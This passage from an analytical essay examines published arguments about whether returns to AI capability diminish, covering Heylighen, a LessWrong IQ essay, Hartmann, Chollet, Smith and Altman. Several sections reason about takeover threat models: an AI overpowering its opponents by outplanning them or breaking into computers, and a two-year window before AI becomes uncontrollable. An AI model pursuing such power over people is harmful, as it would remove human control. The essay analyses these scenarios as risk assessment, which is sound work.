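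The capability estimate assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Real agents always fail at some tasks well within their horizon. If a few of those stayed permanently out of reach, the human share of the work would stop shrinking and the acceleration would end. Even so, at the table's setting, research could still become 2,500 times as fast if 2% of the work always needed people. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could slow progress much sooner. And it treats an AI with better judgment than any human researcher only as a gain in efficiency, so it omits one way an explosion might happen.

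### Mistakes in joining the links

An estimate of one relationship often already includes a bottleneck that belongs to another. Suppose laboratories' output rises with the square root of their AI's capability, mostly because they have to wait for clinical trials. Someone who takes another square root to allow for the trials counts them twice, and calculates that a thousandfold gain in capability raises output 5.6-fold when the correct figure is 32-fold.

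The same mistake can exaggerate progress. Effective compute already includes better algorithms, so adding a separate gain for them counts them twice. Assuming that every copy will think ten times longer while the number of copies stays the same also counts the same compute twice.

Extrapolation errors grow when the relationships are combined. According to Epoch AI, developers can usually trade training compute for running compute over only a few orders of magnitude. With $c = 1$, raising both training and running compute a millionfold appears to multiply output by $10^{12}$. If extra training stops helping after a thousandfold increase, the true figure is $10^9$, so a reasonable formula has overestimated it by a factor of a thousand.

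Uncertainty also compounds when the elasticities are multiplied. If each of three elasticities could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, their product could be anywhere from 0.125 to 8, which covers both steeply diminishing and steeply increasing returns. Multiplying only the middle values hides this range. Middle values can also mislead when an argument needs several conditions to hold at once. In Tadepalli's draws, the median of each ratio was above one, but the median of the smaller ratio in each draw was 0.99.

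Finally, the estimates may come from different periods or populations. Tadepalli's figure for research staff mostly covers the years since late 2022, while the main source for efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. If efficiency improved unusually fast in those 19 months, the ratio of 1.07 is too high, and the true ratio would only have to be 7% lower to fall below one.

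## Published arguments examined step by step

Few authors write arguments that are easy to check. A premise may appear several paragraphs away from the conclusion that depends on it, or the author may have left out a premise they would readily supply if asked. So before calling an argument confused, it makes sense to put its steps in order and try to fill the gaps. Some of the arguments below need only small repairs, while others depend on a premise that nobody has defended.

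### Uncertain domains and near-omniscient power

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* mainly that language models have no drives of their own, and so no motive to harm anyone. His doubts about how powerful AI could become are an additional argument, with these steps:

1. More compute greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess.
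2. Most decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other systems whose future is inherently uncertain.
3. In those domains extra reasoning ability has diminishing returns, because reliable information runs out.
4. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to give an AI the near-omniscient power that extinction scenarios assume.

Heylighen presents this as a point about how intelligence scales with compute, but the distinction between two kinds of problem concerns the second link, from capability to task success. His separate argument about the first link concerns data. Developers have already used most of what people have written, so further training on it should add less and less, and new knowledge has to come from instruments, experiments and people dealing with the world. For the same reason, he doubts that an AI could learn much about the world by rewriting its own code.

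His evidence for step 3 is uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about irreducible error is relevant, although nobody knows how close people are to that limit. He also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of compute. That suggests compute isn't enough to make current agents good researchers, but it doesn't suggest a ceiling, because people's better results show that a more capable agent would have room to improve. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu on AI's modest effect on employment so far, but that effect is a matter of real-world power, and slow adoption could explain it just as well.

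Step 4 has no separate support. To be dangerous, an AI needs only to outdo the people trying to stop it, not to be nearly omniscient, and those people face the same uncertainty. Neither side can forecast the markets a year ahead, and in the betting contest between equal sides, winning 51% of rounds was enough to win everything 98% of the time.

Another of Heylighen's arguments might seem to fill this gap. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider about $4\times10^{88}$ sequences to be sure of finding the best one, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that planning in the open world is harder still. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to list termites, hurricanes, software bugs and every living person, and it could not finish the list with any amount of compute. Removing one obstacle can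 also create another, since replacing wooden beams with metal to stop the termites would expose the factory to rust.

That rules out a perfect plan, but not one better than people can make. Chess engines outplay every human after examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Heylighen explains that language models avoid the explosion by considering only plausible next steps. He thinks they absorb human values along with this sense of what is plausible, so a plan to turn people into paperclips would never occur to them. But this is again a claim about what an AI would want, and an AI that did want something harmful could use the same shortcuts.

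The conclusion about power requires two more premises. The first is that overpowering people depends mainly on predicting uncertain systems, where extra skill soon stops helping. The second is that solving well-structured problems offers no other way to overpower them. The second premise would be hard to defend, because Heylighen lists coding among the problems where compute helps greatly, and finding security holes in software is largely a coding problem. With both premises added, the argument would be fairly strong if an AI had to outplan governments for decades, but weak if it could get what it needed by breaking into computers.

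### An IQ of 300 to 500

The LessWrong essay that equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with 25 to 100 IQ points reaches a similar-sounding conclusion. Its author expects that superintelligence in the early 2030s might have an IQ of 300 to 500, far beyond any human but not godlike.

The calculation's central guess is that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points. It assumes that effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year and leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1000 then takes 18 tenfold increases in effective compute and about nine in training data. The author estimates that better chips could supply about five of the 18 before they reach a physical limit on heat, and would be surprised if better algorithms supplied many more than another five. The remaining eight would have to come from more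 chips and electricity. Data centers already use around 1% of all electrical power, so without dramatic economic growth this expansion could supply only about two of the eight.

The result is very sensitive to the 50-point guess:

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed to go from 100 to 1000 | IQ after ten tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 350 |
| 50 | 18 | 600 |
| 100 | 9 | 1100 |

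At 100 points, better chips and algorithms would be enough to pass 1000 without extra electricity. The best direct measurement the author found points the other way. On unpublished test questions, the leading models rose from an IQ of about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The author treats this rate as a lower bound because models are much better at some kinds of question than others, which slows the rise in their overall score.

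In a later exchange, the author called the analogy with IQ unjustified because the most widely used tests fit scores to a bell curve by design. On such a test, an IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and no population is large enough to include someone with that score. The defensible part of the argument is its claim about the first link, that several more tenfold increases in effective compute are likely by the early 2030s but 18 are unlikely.

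"Godlike", though, describes what a system can do. When a reader asked about the returns to intelligence, the author answered that the economic and scientific returns are hard to estimate because nobody knows how many tasks lie at each level of difficulty or what they are worth. The first minds to reach a new level would probably find many easy successes, so early returns might be much higher than later ones. Solving some problems also makes others easier. For example, several groups may solve a decades-old problem within a month once its last prerequisite becomes available.

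The author doesn't present the conclusion as reassuring. He or she treats a gap of 100 IQ points as decisive in any conflict where the smarter side can choose the terrain, and counts an AI with an IQ of 250 among those that could take over the world. At 50 points per tenfold increase, gaining 100 points takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, or about two years at the assumed rate. The chess example gives some support to the claim that such a gap is decisive, since a hundred times the compute raised the program's expected score to 94%. But chess players start with equal pieces, while a newly built AI might start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

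So anyone who cites the essay as a reason to worry less has added a premise that its author rejects. The essay's own argument is about speed. Unless AI accelerates its own development, systems will pass the human level at a fairly steady pace, and people will have about two years between an AI they might be able to control and one they couldn't.

### Five limits on exponential growth

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023) does draw the reassuring conclusion. It argues against the idea that an AI as smart as people would repeatedly improve itself and grow exponentially into a superintelligence. Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, lists five things that would stop this growth.

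| Limit | Hartmann's reason | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips are improving more slowly than they used to | Compute to capability |
| Algorithms | The largest gains come early, as they did for methods of sorting lists in the 1950s | Compute to capability |
| Data | Models have already trained on much of what people have written | Compute to capability |
| Scientific progress | Experiments take time, and discoveries are getting harder | Task success to power, and the loop back to capability |
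| Predictability | In complex systems, small unknowns soon have large effects | Capability to task success, and so to power |

Hartmann argues that one limit is enough to refute a prediction of exponential growth, because anyone who predicts it is claiming that there will be no constraints at all. This is right about growth that never ends, but growth would only need to last long enough to produce a dangerous AI. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every month. It reaches 32 after five months and 1,024 after ten. If it instead follows an S-curve with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 31 after five months and 506 after ten. If safety depended on the quantity staying below 100, the two curves would be almost equally bad.

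Hartmann recognizes that limits would come too late if they applied only once AI had used up the universe. The argument therefore depends on limits that apply near the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". An AI with ten times human knowledge would be within that margin, and Hartmann doesn't explain why it would be safe.

The argument about data best supports this premise. Hartmann supposes that developers have used a tenth of all books and web pages. Because performance improves only linearly as data grows exponentially, training on the rest would improve it only slightly. Fitting every person with a camera and microphone wouldn't add much, because books already condense what people have learned. Simulations wouldn't help either, since they contain only what their designers know.

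Going from a tenth of the text to all of it increases the data tenfold. Under the LessWrong essay's assumptions, that goes with a hundredfold increase in compute and a gain of about 100 IQ points, which its author considers enough to decide a conflict. Both authors think capability grows with the logarithm of data. Whether the next tenfold increase has a small or decisive effect depends on the later steps in the argument.

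Commenters on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* replied that people learn from far less data than language models do, so better algorithms must be possible. They also noted that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal. One commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to flatten far above the human level. Hartmann answered that much of the brain's training may already have happened during evolution, and that even an AI with excellent algorithms would have to wait for new knowledge from the world.

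Hartmann expected AI to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembered all human knowledge. That limit was too low for mathematics, where models have since solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The original post made an exception for games like Go, where an AI can practice in a perfect simulation, and mathematics seems to belong in the same category because a computer can check a proof.

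Hartmann's point about predictability is a fallback, arguing that unpredictability would limit AI's power to an S-curve even if AI did grow exponentially in intelligence. Changing links this way is legitimate because "even if" marks the change. But if no plan survives contact with the enemy, that applies to the defenders' plans too, so the argument again has the weakness that uncertainty affects both sides.

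Hartmann's argument is stronger as a claim about how fast an AI can improve than as a claim about how far. Where new knowledge requires experiments, an AI can't improve much faster than laboratories can run them, even with many copies working in parallel. People would then have years rather than days to notice a problem and change their laws. That would lower the risk even if the ceiling on improvement were very high, but the argument doesn't establish what an AI might do in fields that need no experiments.

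### A ball that can't get much rounder

Chollet's argument is about where capability ends, whereas the arguments so far are mostly about how quickly gains shrink. His argument could be true regardless of the shape of the curves before that limit. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes at length on Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimality bound. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell explains the ratio as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations.

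One way to measure how efficiently a learner acquires a skill is to divide the smallest number of examples any learner could need by the number that learner does need. If an ideal learner needs 80 examples and a person needs 100, the person's ratio is 80%, and a machine could need at most 20 fewer examples than the person.

A bound on this ratio does not limit what a system can know or do. If knowledge is efficiency multiplied by experience, a machine with the person's ratio of 80% and a million times the experience has a million times the knowledge. Chollet therefore needs two more premises to conclude that future AI will be only marginally better than people. He claims that smart people are already fairly close to the bound, and that they can get most of a machine's further advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, from external tools.

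Neither premise has much evidence. According to Towell, people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. This shows that people are good at such puzzles, but not how many examples an ideal learner would need. Researchers could invent puzzles whose hidden rules come from a known list, then calculate the fewest examples needed to identify each rule. If people needed almost as few, Chollet's first premise would have real support, at least for puzzles of that kind.

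Towell argues that it might hold only for that kind, because no learning method is best for every problem and human minds evolved to handle problems with a few variables at a time. The theorem behind the first reason averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to find, so it doesn't by itself show that people are bad at any real problem. Towell's better evidence is AlphaFold. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts interact, and researchers with supercomputers had tried for decades to predict it before AlphaFold succeeded.

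Towell uses the same example to answer the premise about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can think about only seven or so at once, and some patterns exist only in the whole set. If a lamp lights only when an odd number of 500 switches are up, someone who knows the position of 499 switches still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether it is on. With a notebook, a person who knew the rule could go through the switches one by one and get the right answer, so Towell understates how much the notebook helps. But discovering the rule would be much harder than applying it.

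Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people use. But if every AI counts as a human tool, the premise is true only by definition, because no AI can be far ahead of people with tools.

On Noahpinion, Smith takes Chollet's conjecture seriously, having suggested something like it a year earlier. Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when talking about where to get lunch, perhaps because nobody could be much better at choosing lunch.

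Smith's explanation is that data is scarce and that chaos makes some information infeasible to extract. These factors limit how well a task can be done, whereas Chollet's limit applies to the learner. Better measurements would raise the limit on a weather forecast, but they wouldn't change the best possible conversion ratio. If an AI's lunch recommendations stop improving, that alone doesn't show which of the two limits is responsible.

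Smith describes two ways, besides running more copies, in which AI could transform the economy despite a ceiling on intelligence. One is to collect knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. No single employee knows how to make them, because the method consists of many small tricks spread among many people. An AI that watched the employees through cameras and sensors might learn the tricks and suggest better ones.

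The other way is to use what Smith calls cloud laws, regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of communication, and then language models learned to communicate without them. Smith says that if many other phenomena are like this, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with older tools could keep up.

Smith attributes these gains to a computer's capacity for data rather than to raw intelligence. On a broader definition, finding a pattern that no person can grasp also counts as intelligence, and the supposed ceiling near the human level disappears. Such a ceiling is still plausible for tasks that people already do well and for which everyone has little data, but this supports a conclusion about power only if the outcome depends on those tasks.

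### Logarithmic intelligence and super-exponential value

Sam Altman reaches the opposite conclusion in *Three Observations*. He argues that intelligence grows logarithmically with resources, but that its value grows super-exponentially as intelligence increases. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon, although logarithmic returns can sound like a reason to stop.

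The two claims are consistent. One is about the first link, the other is about the two later links taken together, and "intelligence" means the same thing in both. By the faster-than-exponential test, returns to resources increase if value grows more than tenfold with each tenfold increase in resources. Suppose, for illustration, that the first tenfold increase doubles the value, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on:

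| Resources | Intelligence | Value | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 64 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 32,768 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 2,097,152 | 2.1 |

Value per unit falls at first, because multiplying value by 2, 4 or 8 doesn't make up for ten times the cost. It rises from the fourth increase onwards, and by the last row it is above its starting level. Altman's pairing therefore gives increasing returns to resources, but only beyond some point, and an investor who saw only the first four rows would have found no reason to continue.

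*Three Observations* gives no evidence that value grows this way. Its main example is an AI software engineer with the skills of someone a few years into the job, multiplied to a thousand or a million copies. This shows the value of more copies at one level of intelligence, so it isn't evidence of what a higher level would be worth.

According to OpenAI's *a business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, a factor of 9.5, while revenue grew tenfold from $2 billion. As a rough estimate, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is therefore about 1.02, almost exactly the value of 1 that separates diminishing from increasing returns to compute. If intelligence is the logarithm of compute, revenue grew roughly exponentially with intelligence. With super-exponential growth, the elasticity would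 have kept rising, but OpenAI reports that revenue and compute both roughly tripled each year.

The result is less favorable if we count effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If that estimate is right, effective compute grew about 85-fold over the two years, and the elasticity falls to about 0.5.

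These figures can mislead in either direction. Altman says the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, so users may gain far more than the company collects. But more compute lets OpenAI serve more customers with the same model, which raises revenue without any gain in intelligence. Revenue also pays for compute, so the two would tend to grow together anyway.

The LessWrong essay starts from the same logarithm but reaches a different conclusion, that the value of a model's work grows only with the square root of its training compute. A model that is 100 IQ points smarter takes a hundred times the training compute and costs roughly ten times as much to run, and in a settled market its work should be worth about ten times as much. This reasoning assumes that cheaper models could do most of the work, so it might fail for a model that solves a problem no other can.

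A direct test would keep the number of copies fixed and compare what customers pay for an hour's work by successive models. If Altman is right, each tenfold increase in resources should multiply that price by a larger factor than the previous increase did. Returns to resources increase only if that factor also exceeds ten.

Even then, the conclusion about investment would need another premise, because investors' returns come from revenue and Altman's claim is about value to society. If competitors can offer the same intelligence a year later for a tenth of the price, most of the value goes to users. The argument is strongest for a company that expects to stay ahead long enough to charge for each new level of intelligence before its price falls.

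### Equivocations, defended chains and shorthand

The argument from scaling laws to explosive self-improvement equivocates on the phrase "diminishing returns to intelligence". The phrase changes meaning between premises, and the conclusion depends on the change.

Altman's argument uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout, and its conclusion about returns to resources follows from its premises, but one essential premise has no evidence behind it. More data could show whether that premise is true, whereas an argument that equivocates needs someone to state its missing premise before data can help.

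Hartmann argues in steps, giving separate reasons for the limits on data, the slowness of experiments and the unpredictability of the world. The argument about unpredictability is explicitly for readers whom the other two haven't convinced. Someone who thinks the data limit is much higher than Hartmann does should dispute that step rather than accuse the post of confusing different kinds of returns.

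Writers also use shorthand. Smith, for example, introduces several ideas by saying that intelligence itself is subject to diminishing returns, though some concern a limit on learners and others a limit on the information available. Smith then explains each idea, and the conclusion that AI could still bring huge gains holds under either limit, so a charitable reader can supply the distinction.

Deciding is harder when a single phrase covers two links, as "near-omniscient power" does in Heylighen's argument. The hidden premise is that an AI that can't predict nearly everything can't overpower people. If Heylighen accepts this premise, it needs separate evidence. If he doesn't, his argument shows only that an AI won't know nearly everything, which people who fear AI can accept.
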